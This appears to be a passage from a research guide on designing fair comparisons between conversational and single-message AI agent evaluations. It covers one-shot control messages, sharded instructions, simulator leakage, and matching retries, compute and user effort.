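The split of C − O therefore depends on the order in which the facts are added. In the shop with 64 pairs, the new preference adds 25 points when it follows the four known ones. Added directly to the opening request, it would add 6.25 points, and the rest would be attributed to the withheld preferences. Adding the known preferences first is a sensible choice because a user could have stated them without a conversation, while the other order would require a user to state a preference before forming it.

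### Why an ideal agent needs no conversation if the user discovers nothing

An ideal agent has correct beliefs about what users might want and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the transcript of a conversation depends only on what the user knew at the start, the agent's questions, and chance variation in how the user phrases things. Then an ideal agent that is given everything the user knew at the start in one message does at least as well, on average, as it would after the conversation.

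The proof is that an agent with everything the user knew can simulate both sides of the conversation. It generates the questions and the user's answers, with the same random variation, so each possible transcript is as likely as it would be in the real conversation. By then taking the action the conversational agent would have taken, it gets the same average score, and it is free to choose a better action.

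In symbols, let K be the user's starting knowledge and T the transcript. The assumption is that

P(T | θ) = Σ Q(T | K) P(K | θ),

where the sum runs over everything the user might have known, and Q describes how questions and noise turn that knowledge into a transcript. The true preferences θ do not appear in Q, so they can affect the transcript only through what the user knew.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies this relation in general. It treats any source of information as an "experiment" that produces observations with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every decision, any result a decision-maker can achieve with the second is also achievable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever one can produce the second experiment's observations by adding randomness to the first's.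 The argument about conversations needs only this direction. The 1951 paper proves the converse only for two possible states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Economists call the noisier version a garbling. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. Anyone with the better signal can produce the worse one by reversing it at random one time in three, but nobody can turn the worse signal into the better one. A conversation in which the user only repeats things they already knew is a garbling of those things.

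Applied to ideal agents, the argument puts the scores in order. If the user discovers nothing and the other assumptions hold, then

O ≤ C ≤ D ≤ P.

If the user does discover something during the conversation, C may rise above D, though still not above P. So if an ideal agent does better in conversation than with full disclosure, something relevant must have entered the transcript that the user did not know at the start. In the shop with 64 pairs, even skilful questions about the four known preferences cannot raise the chance of success above 25% unless the conversation also reveals something about the fifth or sixth.

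Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank every pair of messages. If the recap contains the plate but not the size, and the full-disclosure message contains the size but not the plate, neither is a garbling of the other. Which one leads to a better purchase depends on the scoring key, and counting the preferences in each message wouldn't show which it is.

### Where real users and models break the assumptions

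The argument assumes that the full-disclosure message contains everything the user knew. A researcher can guarantee this for a simulated user by copying the known preferences from the profile, but people forget things. If the shopper in the control leaves out their size again, D falls to 0.5, and the whole gain from conversation appears to come from discovery.

The comparison also assumes that nothing else gets into the transcript, but the evaluator's verdict often leaks in. In the simulation method of Laban and colleagues, which *Found in Conversation* (2026) also uses, the assistant gets another piece of the instruction and another try after a wrong answer, as long as any pieces are left. An ideal agent would learn nothing new from the verdict on a maths problem, because it could check its own answer, but a real model benefits from the extra tries.

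When the scoring key contains preferences the user hasn't formed, even an ideal agent would benefit from being told whether its choice was correct. In the shop with 64 pairs, four remain after full disclosure. If a grader with the complete key rejects the agent's first choice and lets it pick again, its chance of success rises from 25% to 50%, the same as if the shopper had discovered a fifth preference. By contrast, a shopper who rejected the pair after noticing a feature they now wanted would have actually discovered a preference.

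Tang and colleagues show how much rejections can improve a model's plans even when the model is poor at asking questions. One of their models, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, and almost none of its first plans could be carried out. After at most two rejections and revisions, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is an unusable one. They therefore judge how well a model asks questions by its first plan and report the last plan separately.

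Real models are also imperfect, and their failures can raise or lower C − D. Laban and colleagues found a 25-point drop when they spread an instruction over several messages. Such a drop lowers C, so it can hide discovery but can't create a false appearance of it. Failures in the one-shot condition are more dangerous because they lower D. In the experiments of Saracay and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini led shoppers to the right film 46% of the time through conversation but found it only 17% of the time with the complete preferences upfront, partly because it often kept searching and never finished. Conversation can't have provided more information than the complete profile, so the model must have handled the complete profile badly. If a full-disclosure control fails in the same way, the conversation will appear to have led to discovery when its only advantage was that the model didn't have to process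 a long brief.

Assuming that the agent has correct beliefs is another idealisation. Dong and colleagues ask a language model to state its probabilities and predict how the user would answer. They limit it to questions with a fixed set of answers to keep the calculation manageable. The resulting values are estimates of what an ideal agent would compute. A model with poor estimates may ask the wrong questions in conversation or draw the wrong conclusions from a full brief.

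The imitation argument also requires the same goal and the same available actions in both conditions. The bargaining example breaks this requirement because the shop sets its price by the shopper's limit. A conversation that changes the shopper's preferences also breaks it if the evaluator scores the result against the new preferences.

The argument is about average scores and ignores effort. QuantEcon describes a consumer who pays for information about a product's quality and stops buying when a little more would cost more than it is worth. Similarly, writing down every preference takes effort. To test for discovery, researchers should compare scores before deducting anything for that effort. Otherwise a conversation could beat full disclosure just because it was less tedious.

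### The ceiling and the test

The complete-profile control gives the agent perfect information about everything the evaluator will score. Conversation cannot improve on that, but it can fall short if the agent fails to ask, the user never formed a preference, or the model mishandles what the user said. P − C measures the total loss.

This is a useful quantity, and several researchers use it well. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) includes an "oracle" that picks the best response using explicit knowledge of the user, as an upper limit for methods that have to ask. Pranav M R and colleagues remove details from complete image descriptions and train an assistant to get them back from a simulated user. Their measure, "recovered utility", is the share of the removed details that the final description contains, weighted by importance:

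recovered utility = (weight of removed details recovered) / (weight of all removed details).

A value of 1 means the assistant reached the ceiling. An assistant can recover some details by guessing, so a value of 0.5 does not necessarily mean the conversation brought out half of them. The simulated user has the complete description from the start, so the ceiling coincides with full disclosure.

Tang and colleagues call their version of P − C the "asking gap". For each of 43 tasks, they take the loss of a model's first plan after asking questions and subtract the model's loss when it has all the facts.

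| Model | Questions per task | Loss after asking | Loss with all facts | Asking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

For all four models, missing information caused more loss than planning errors did. But the gap between a model's losses with and without the facts is a poor way to rank models by itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest gap, but it did worse than GPT-6.1 Sol both with and without the facts. Its gap is small partly because it planned badly even with all the facts. On the 17 large tasks for which the researchers could compute the best plan exactly, its average loss was 0.59 with all the facts and 1.0 without them. Tang and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with a model's loss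 when it has all the facts.

These gaps would be just as large without discovery, and this benchmark involves none. In the shop with 64 pairs, P − C is 75 points whether the shopper formed a new preference that the agent then mishandled or formed none. The size of the loss relative to the ceiling therefore doesn't show whether the user discovered anything. An agent that asks excellent questions of a user who already knows everything will also come close to P.

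Of the four one-shot conditions, only the full-disclosure control can test for discovery, because it contains everything the user could have stated alone and nothing more. The opening-only baseline contains less than that, so a conversational agent can beat it just by asking for a shoe size. The recap control already contains whatever the conversation brought out, so it is good for measuring the effect of form but leaves nothing new for the conversation to add. The complete-profile control includes details the user could not have stated, such as a carbon-fibre plate that the shopper has not yet heard of.

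## How can one message carry the same information as a conversation?

Mistakes in the message written for a full-disclosure or recap control distort the comparison. If the message omits the shopper's size, the conversation looks more helpful than it was. Describing the carbon-fibre plate as essential, when the shopper only said it looked interesting, gives the one-shot agent more information than the conversation supplied.

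Laban and colleagues, who found the 25-point drop described earlier, developed a careful method for moving facts between one message and several. They work in the easier direction, splitting a complete instruction into parts, so they can always compare the parts with the original.

### Taking an instruction apart

One example is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours.

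The researchers split the problem into five short statements called shards. The first gives only the aim, which is to find out how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four are that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably say three hours.

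Together, the shards must keep all the information needed for the answer. The first shard must state the aim, and the rest must make sense in any order. Each shard must contain a single piece of information, so that there are as many shards as possible, and the wording must stay close to the original.

The researchers make the shards in four steps.

1. GPT-4o marks the separate pieces of information in the instruction. The researchers drop any instruction with fewer than three.
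2. GPT-4o rewrites each piece as something a user might say and puts the aim first.
3. A model attempts the task ten times with the original instruction, ten times with all the shards in one list, and ten times with the list shuffled after the opening shard. On average, both lists have to reach at least 80% of the original's score.
4. Two of the researchers read every remaining set and edit or reject it, which usually takes one to three minutes per instruction.

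Shuffling the list exposes shards that make sense only after another shard, such as "and 15 minutes for the other band". Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) provides the code, so other researchers can apply the method to their own tasks.

### Five ways to deliver the same facts

Once an instruction has been split into pieces, a researcher can deliver them in several ways. Laban and colleagues defined five settings. The scores below are GPT-4o's averages on the four tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

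| Setting | What the model receives | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All the shards in one message, as a bulleted list | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | A conversation with at most one new shard per message | 59.1 |
| RECAP | A SHARDED conversation, then one more message listing every shard | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | A conversation in which each message adds a shard and repeats all the earlier ones | 65.3 |

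The main experiment compared FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED for 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran about 600 instructions ten times each per model and setting. This produced over 200,000 simulated conversations and cost around $5,000. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the shard that best fitted the conversation so far and rewording it to sound natural.

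CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, while SHARDED scores averaged 39% lower than FULL. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. The 39% is a proportional loss averaged over tasks, so low-scoring tasks count as much as high-scoring ones, and the figure is not directly comparable with the 25-point drop.

The CONCAT result suggests that the shards lost little information, but some scores fell by more than the average. The three weakest models kept only 86% to 92% of their scores with the list. GPT-4o's score for table captions, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference caption, fell from 42.1 to 32.2, or 76% of the original. A researcher studying captions would need a better list.

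For the four tasks in the table, the total loss splits into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

33.9 = 2.1 + 31.8.

The 2.1 points are the net effect of turning the instruction into a list, including any loss of information. The 31.8 points are the drop from spreading that list over a conversation, even though the scoring for SHARDED counts the model's best attempt. Without CONCAT, a sceptic could attribute the drop to information missing from the shards.

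SNOWBALL shows that forgetting can't be the main problem. Its final message contains every shard, as CONCAT's does, yet GPT-4o scored 25.6 points lower than it did with CONCAT. The obvious difference is that in SNOWBALL the model also sees its own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those attempts even after receiving the missing facts.

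### Why RECAP is not a recap control

A recap control gives the list to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the closest equivalent is CONCAT, rather than the similarly named RECAP. RECAP gives the list at the end of the old conversation, where the model can still see all its wrong guesses. In a later version of the paper, Laban and colleagues add that the final message also tells the model its earlier solutions were incorrect.

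GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of SHARDED conversations. RECAP's extra message raised the success rate by 17.5 points, so it fixed about 43% of those failures. A fresh copy with the list could solve far more of them. It succeeded 90.9% of the time overall, so it must have been able to solve at least 31.8 of the 40.9 points, or 78%.

Using RECAP for the score R would change the measured effect of conversational form (C − R) from −31.8 points to −17.5. If the full-disclosure message were the same list, the measured value of what the conversation added (R − D) would then be −14.3 points. It should be about zero, because the two messages would contain the same facts.

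### How far newer models have closed the gap

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared old and new models on 627 instructions from the same six tasks. It scored only the final answer, which is stricter than counting the best attempt.

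| Model | Points lost from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's, and Grok 4.5's is 15% smaller. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions (FULL) but not the smallest loss. These figures include any effect of rewording, because Li and colleagues ran no CONCAT condition. Neither follow-up covers the GPT-6 models, so the loss may have shrunk further. But a 14-point loss would still hide more than half of the 25-point benefit that the new preference brought in the 64-pair shop.

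To test how much of the loss comes from the model's earlier replies, Li and colleagues replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Across nearly 3,000 conversations, the average score rose by only 2.7 points, compared with an average gap of about 19. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software tools but fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work.

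Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, found a larger effect by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on references that left out its own earlier replies. Its SHARDED accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, which closed more than half of the gap. Its accuracy on complete instructions changed by no more than 2.3 points on any task. The training didn't add any facts to the test conversations, so much of the original loss must have come from facts the model had received but failed to use.

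The two results differ partly because deleting replies also deletes whatever was good in them, whereas training changes what the model writes. Both results are reasons to start a recap control with a fresh copy of the model, since old replies left in the context may help or hurt, and the researcher can't predict which.

### When a faithful list still misleads

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the 80% rule to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They took 750 questions that each require combining several facts and turned them into conversations. They then tested ten models with seven search methods and once with no documents.

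The rule requires CONCAT to keep at least 80% of the FULL score. When Handa and Azad checked this without documents, all five question sets passed, and the largest model from each family kept 94.3% of its FULL score. Once the systems could search, answers from conversations scored 11.7% lower than answers to the original questions, even when the search query contained everything the user had said so far. For some search methods, much of that loss appeared when the question was turned into a list, before any conversation took place.

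Handa and Azad call this "lost in translation". A search method that works directly on the wording of a query may return different documents when the query is rephrased, even if a person would read both versions the same way. A message can therefore contain every fact, pass the check when it is run without documents, and still put the complete system at a disadvantage. A shopping agent that searches a catalogue with the shopper's words has the same weakness, so researchers should run the check on the whole agent.

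The method can also add information. Handa and Azad noticed that the model splitting the questions sometimes put an intermediate answer into a shard or did part of the reasoning. For example, a user could give the clue that a show was created by whoever voices Glenn Quagmire, but asking who voices him turns the clue into a step towards the solution. They banned both kinds of leak and reviewed all 750 sets by hand. In a one-shot control, such leaks would raise the score and make the conversation look less useful than it was.

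Even with the same facts, the format of the single message can decide whether conversation appears to help. *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for models that take part in spoken conversations, tests the original question (FULL), a list in a single message (CONCAT) and a conversation (SHARDED). GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the original question, 81.6% with the list and 76.6% in conversation, so conversation raised accuracy by 6.6 points relative to the original question but lowered it by 5.0 relative to the list. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the original question (85.0%) than with the list (80.0%), and scored 55.0% in conversation. GPT-4o Realtime may have done better with the list because short separate statements are easier to follow by ear, but the scores alone can't establish the reason.

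### What the simulated user does to the facts

CONCAT joins the shards as the researchers wrote them, but in a SHARDED conversation the simulator rewords each shard before the model sees it. CONCAT therefore can't be used to detect errors introduced by the rewording, a limitation that matters for any study with simulated users.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) reports that the simulator in Laban and colleagues' test sometimes made a requirement ambiguous, changed it or left out an important detail. In the snowball problem, for example, "two melt every 15 minutes" might become "a few melt now and then". No assistant could then work out the right answer, but a wrong answer would still count as a conversational failure.

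The researchers took problems that a model had repeatedly failed in conversation. For each failure, they gave GPT-5 the original question and the user's messages, and asked whether the messages still contained enough information to solve the problem. They removed the problems GPT-5 flagged as missing information: 3 of 23 maths problems, 6 of 25 coding problems and none of 25 database problems. Their manual review suggested that GPT-5 flagged only clear cases and missed others.

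Laban and colleagues had found far fewer errors when they checked a sample of conversations by hand. In that sample, 96% of the simulator's messages revealed exactly one complete shard, and errors affected the validity of about 2% of conversations. The two findings are compatible because the November study looked only at hard problems that the model had failed, where distorted messages would be more common. The overall rate of distortion is probably low, but the distortions do lower the conversation score.

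To keep the simulator's errors from skewing the comparison, a researcher can build the recap from the messages the simulator actually sent. If the simulator garbled the melting rate, the fresh copy of the model should get the garbled version too. Comparing these results with those from a second recap, built from the original shards, then shows how much the simulator's errors hurt performance.

### Rebuilding a real conversation

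Real conversations are harder because there is no original instruction to compare the message with. Tannenbaum tested how much a short reconstruction preserves in *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026). He took 180 English conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from a public one, and had GPT-5.4-mini answer the final user message under three conditions: with the whole conversation, with only the final message, and with the final message plus a reconstruction of everything before it.

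The same model wrote the reconstructions, which were limited to 160 words and had a median length of 111. Its instructions were to record the user's goals, limits, corrections, choices and open questions, and to keep the assistant's suggestions separate from the user's requirements. It didn't see the final message, so it couldn't tailor the reconstructions to that message.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did next, such as by recommending a different product or ignoring a stated limit. Differences in style or detail didn't count. Without the earlier messages, 44.7% of answers differed in this way from those based on the whole conversation. With the reconstruction, 30.8% did (95% confidence interval 20.2% to 42.1%).

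Yet the answers were about equally good. On a scale from 0 to 4, answers based on the whole conversation averaged 3.80, those based on the reconstruction averaged 3.78, and those based on the final message alone averaged 3.31. A researcher who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the reconstruction had lost almost nothing.

Some of the 30.8% may not be due to lost information. Tannenbaum generated one answer per condition, and a model may recommend different products when it answers the same conversation twice. A second answer to each full conversation would have shown how often this happens. The judge was also less consistent on this comparison, giving the same verdict in 85% of cases repeated with the answers in a different order. So 30.8% is better read as an upper estimate of how often the reconstruction changed the answer than as a measure of what it left out.

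Tannenbaum suggests that a summary could lose the order in which the user rejected alternatives, a hesitation, or the fact that a suggestion came from the assistant. Suppose the agent offers our shopper a trail-running shoe and the shopper replies "hmm, maybe". A summary that describes the shopper as "interested in trail shoes" mistakes a polite reply for a preference.

### Who should write the summary

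Laban and colleagues advise users who are stuck to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new chat. This is an informal recap control, but it has a weakness for experiments because the model writes the summary with its own mistakes still in context.

The November study tested a similar situation. Its method uses one model to extract the user's requirements and feed them back to the assistant. When the extracting model saw only the user's messages, accuracy was 80% on maths, 53% on code and 32% on databases. When it also saw the assistant's replies, accuracy fell to 40%, 11% and 8%. These are single runs on about 20 hard problems each, so the exact size of each drop means little, but all three are large. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap.

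Asking for a faithful summary of the whole conversation didn't help either. On 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% in ordinary conversation and 53.3% or less with such summaries. It solved 63.6% with the shards joined into one message, and 75.7% when another model rebuilt the requirements from the user's messages. The rebuilt version also included earlier work that the second model considered correct, so better wording isn't the only possible explanation for the higher score. Still, the 12-point difference between the joined and rebuilt versions suggests that scores for "the same information in one message" can vary with how the message is constructed.

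A model asked to summarise a problem may also solve it. In one part of the November study, 47% of the texts produced for maths problems contained the answer. When those cases were excluded, the method no longer improved maths scores. If a recap control leaked answers in this way, it would measure how well the model writing the recap and the model being tested solve the problem together.

If a recap leaves out the assistant's side entirely, the user's references to it become unclear. "I'll take the second one" makes no sense without the list of shoes the assistant offered. In a customer service test involving telephone problems, agents that lost all their own earlier messages scored 0%, because those messages held the results of their diagnostic checks. A recap therefore has to spell out what the user was referring to, but leave out the assistant's guesses and conclusions. The agent that receives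 the recap also needs the same tools as the first agent, so that it can look up whatever the first agent found.

### A procedure for writing and checking the message

The following steps combine these lessons. They apply when the researcher writes the message. People who write their own messages may leave out information, which is a separate problem.

1. List the facts. For a recap control, go through the user's messages and record each preference, where it appeared, how firm it was and whether the agent suggested it first. If the user changed their mind, keep the latest version. The shopper's list has four entries: white, under $80, size 9, and a carbon-fibre plate that the shopper asked for after the agent showed one. For a full-disclosure control, use the simulated user's profile and include everything the user could have answered at the start, which rules out the plate.

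2. Write the message from the list, without going back to the agent's replies except to resolve references. Keep the user's words where possible, replace "that one" with the thing itself, and leave a "maybe" as a "maybe". The shopper's recap could be: "I'm looking for white running shoes under $80 in size 9. I'd also like a carbon-fibre plate in the sole." Deleting the second sentence gives the full-disclosure message. Because the two are otherwise identical, any reliable difference between their scores comes from the plate.

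3. Have a second reader recover the facts. Someone who has seen neither the list nor the conversation reads the message and writes down every preference and how firm it seems. The researcher compares this with the list and looks for facts that are missing, altered or added. A different model can do the reading for a large study if a person checks a sample. The reader should do the same with the user's messages from the conversation, in order to catch a simulator that has turned "under $80" into "fairly cheap".

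4. Vary the order and format. Write at least a paragraph, a bulleted list and a shuffled list before looking at any scores. Shuffling works only if each statement makes sense by itself. Handa and Azad kept their shards in order because later ones used phrases such as "that person", so a researcher would have to replace these with names or descriptions first. Report the average score and the range across versions. If the range is wider than the gap between the conversation and the control, the gap may be due to wording. Picking the version with the highest score on the same tasks would make the control look better than it is.

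5. Test for loss. Where a complete original exists, run it and the new message several times each with the whole agent, and compare the averages. The 80% rule is a reasonable way to throw out bad messages, but it is too loose to show that a message is equivalent. In the 64-pair shop, a conversation that revealed no new preference scored 25%, the same as full disclosure. A message that lost a fifth of its score would still pass, yet it would lower full disclosure to 20%, and the resulting 5-point gap would look like discovery.

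Ten runs per task are also too few to judge a single message. If the original always succeeds, the list needs eight successes out of ten to pass, and a message with a true success rate of 70% will pass 38% of the time. Averaging over many tasks gives a much better estimate. Conversations need repeated runs even more than messages, because Laban and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad conversations about the same instruction.

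With real conversations, no original exists, so the researcher has to rely mainly on the second reader's comparison. The researcher can also generate the final answer twice from the full conversation and count how often the two differ, which gives the baseline missing from Tannenbaum's study. Finally, the researcher can delete a fact on purpose. If removing "size 9" from the shopper's message doesn't lower the score, the test could not have detected an accidental loss of that fact.

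## What else must be equal between the two conditions?

When the shopper's single message has passed every check and contains exactly the right facts, the conversational agent may still have had more tries at the purchase, run more searches, taken more of the shopper's time, or dealt with a simulated shopper that knew the answer in advance. Any of these can raise C above D even if the shopper discovers nothing.

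### Attempts and feedback

Because the simulations of Laban and colleagues allow another try after a wrong answer, a conversation with five user messages can include five tries, compared with one for a single message. Suppose each try succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others, and a perfect checker stops the conversation at the first success. The chance of success is then

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%.

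The conversation would lead by 52 percentage points even though none of its answers was any better than the one-shot answer.

Real tries are rarely independent, so the advantage is usually smaller. A model that gave the same answer every time would gain nothing from five tries. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first answered in the first fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth, even though answering early left the most chances to try again.

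Tests of recommender systems can be more lenient. In *Re2A* (2026), the simulated user has one hidden target item and continues the session after a wrong recommendation, for up to 20 system turns. In the 64-pair shop, where the opening request leaves 16 pairs, an agent under this rule could always find the right pair by offering them one by one, without asking any questions.

In programming, automatic tests can check each attempt, which makes it easier to separate the value of feedback from the value of trying again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small coding models up to eight retries after a failed program. In one condition, the retry prompt included the failed program and the test output. In another, called blind resampling, it contained only the original request. The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt, 68.8% with feedback and 74.9% with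 blind resampling. For the largest model, the two methods were statistically tied. Models tended to copy the failed program when the prompt included it. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

Stronger models make better use of feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five attempts guided by error messages with five independent attempts. The error messages helped two models, made no difference for a third and gave worse results than independent attempts for the weakest. Even so, most of the improvement came from trying again. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 82.9% on its first attempt to 93.3% with error messages, but independent attempts reached 90.9%, so feedback accounts for only 2.4 of the 10.4 points gained. This split is approximate because the independent attempts also used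 a setting that makes answers more varied.

The simplest remedy is to score one final answer in each condition. The agent can make any suggestions during the conversation, but the evaluator scores only the last purchase and doesn't reveal whether an earlier suggestion was right. If a researcher wants to allow several tries, both conditions need the same maximum, with a fresh copy of the model making each one-shot try. Matching the number of tries actually used would be unfair, because a conversation that succeeded by luck on its first try would leave the one-shot model with only one try at that task.

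### Who makes the final choice

A shortlist also gives the agent several tries, because the user picks the best option. In the 64-pair shop, full disclosure leaves four possible pairs, so an agent that picks one has a 25% chance of being right. If it can show the shopper two of the four, and the shopper recognises the right one on sight, the chance rises to 50%. A study that allows a shortlist only in the conversational condition could therefore report a 25-point gain that came entirely from the shortlist.

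The one-shot user should get the same selection step, with the same number of options, the same presentation and the same time to choose. Each agent should fill the list using the information it has. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* instead gives its methods a shared pool of candidate answers to choose from. Half of the pool comes from the question alone, and the other half covers a range of possible interests. This prevents a method from winning just because it generated better candidates, but it would also hide a shopping agent's skill at finding products another agent missed.

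The shortlist can prompt discovery, since the shopper may see a carbon-fibre plate there for the first time. If both conditions include a shortlist, C − D measures what the conversation adds beyond what the list prompts. To measure everything the shopper discovered, a researcher should have the agent make the final choice in both conditions.

### Computation and tools

A conversation also uses more computation than a single reply. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a shopper sends eight messages of 20 tokens each, and the agent answers each with 200 tokens. The model rereads the whole conversation before every reply, so the t-th reply involves 220t tokens. The total is

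220 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,920 tokens.

A single message containing all 160 of the shopper's tokens, plus one 200-token reply, takes 360 tokens. The conversation uses as many tokens as 22 of these one-shot exchanges, not counting searches.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined the same problem in nine studies of systems in which several copies of a model exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, the group beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could generate several answers and combine them. One of the studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), found average accuracies of 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for a debate among five copies and 74.7% for a majority vote among five separate answers. These systems have no user with private knowledge, so the audit doesn't test discovery, but it shows how misleading a baseline given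 less compute can be.

*PACE* lists six resources to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. Matching all six at once is usually impossible, so researchers choose which to match before they see the results. A claim that communication helped requires a baseline that used at least as much of each chosen resource as the conversational agent, and a claim that it didn't help requires a baseline that used no more. Suppose the conversational agent ran 12 catalogue searches and the one-shot agent ran four. If the conversational agent wins, the extra searches may be the reason. If it ties or loses, the extra searches can't explain the result.

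Researchers should also test several ways of using the one-shot agent's budget on separate practice tasks, then use the best one in the real comparison. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) found that letting a model repeatedly revise its own answer did not consistently help, and one small model's score on a maths competition fell from 13.4 to 3.3. Extra samples can also hurt if the system chooses among them badly. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), models wrote database queries. When GPT-4o could generate three candidates and keep the first that returned anything, its score fell from 0.527 to 0.467, while a method that corrected queries against the database reached 0.542 on the same budget. The sampling condition also used more varied answers, so poor selection may not be the only cause. Both agents also need the same catalogue, search tool and stock.

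Even when the two conditions have well-matched budgets, the result of a comparison at a single budget can depend on the size the researcher chose. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, ranked its four leading agents at eight different turn limits and found six different orders. GPT-6 Astra was last of the four through the third turn but first by the eighth.

### User effort

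A person who spends five minutes talking to an agent has more time to remember their shoe size than someone who spends one minute writing a message. Experimenters can either give the message writer the full five minutes or limit the conversation to the time or number of words that the message takes. Time is the better measure with real people because word counts miss the time spent reading the agent's replies. With simulators, words are usually the only practical measure.

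Counting questions is an easy but crude way to measure a user's effort. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a design assistant that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes/no questions because they take different amounts of effort to answer. Ge and colleagues compare methods after the same number of questions, and only within the same answer format, which shows whether a method asks better questions or just more of them. With multiple-choice questions, their own method kept recovering facts after two alternatives had largely levelled off, so its lead came partly from asking further questions.

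Researchers who leave effort unequal should report it separately from the score. Suppose the conversation scores 1 and takes five minutes, while full disclosure scores 0.75 and takes two. The conversation is the better service only if the shopper thinks the extra 0.25 is worth three more minutes. Simulated users can't make that judgement. *ConvApparel*, a Google Research article about a collection of shopping conversations, lists "unreasonable patience" among the common faults of simulated users. A simulated shopper may answer 30 questions that would have made a real shopper leave.

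### Simulators that know too much

*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) argues that when simulated users have predefined preferences, the evaluation of a recommender system can turn into a guessing game. Suppose a shopper's hidden instructions name the shoe with the carbon-fibre plate. The simulator may ask for "something with a stiff sole" before the agent has shown any shoes, revealing a preference the shopper shouldn't have yet. The full-disclosure message doesn't contain this preference, so the scores look the same as if the agent had discovered it. *ConvApparel* (2026), the paper behind the shopping collection, cites *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) on data leakage that artificially inflates performance.

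The answer can also leak into a one-shot message. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that the "correct" item in recorded dialogues may have come up earlier in the same conversation, which can make a system look better than it is. A recap control has the same problem if it includes the shopper's final message, "I'll take the second pair", with "the second pair" replaced by the product's name. The recap should include the shopper's preferences but not their acceptance of a particular product.

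Keeping the target out of the simulator's instructions removes the most direct leak. *Interplay* trains separate models to play the user and the recommender, and neither has access to a predetermined target item. Both use preference summaries and attributes of the target, however, so some information could still leak. A researcher can check for this by pairing the simulated shopper with an agent that only replies "Please go on". If the shopper still asks for a carbon-fibre plate, the preference came from the instructions.

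### Look-ahead bias

A simulator can also be given too much information about how the conversation will end. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) analysed simulators trained on recorded conversations. Usually, a language model labels each complete conversation, for example as "ends up frustrated", and the simulator learns to produce the user's messages from that label. But the user may have become frustrated because the recorded agent was unhelpful. Given the same label, the simulator will act frustrated even with an excellent agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias.

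They give an example with two products. Customers buy product 1 in 80% of cases when an agent recommends it, and product 0 in 20%. The recorded agent recommended each half the time, so its customers bought something in 50% of conversations:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

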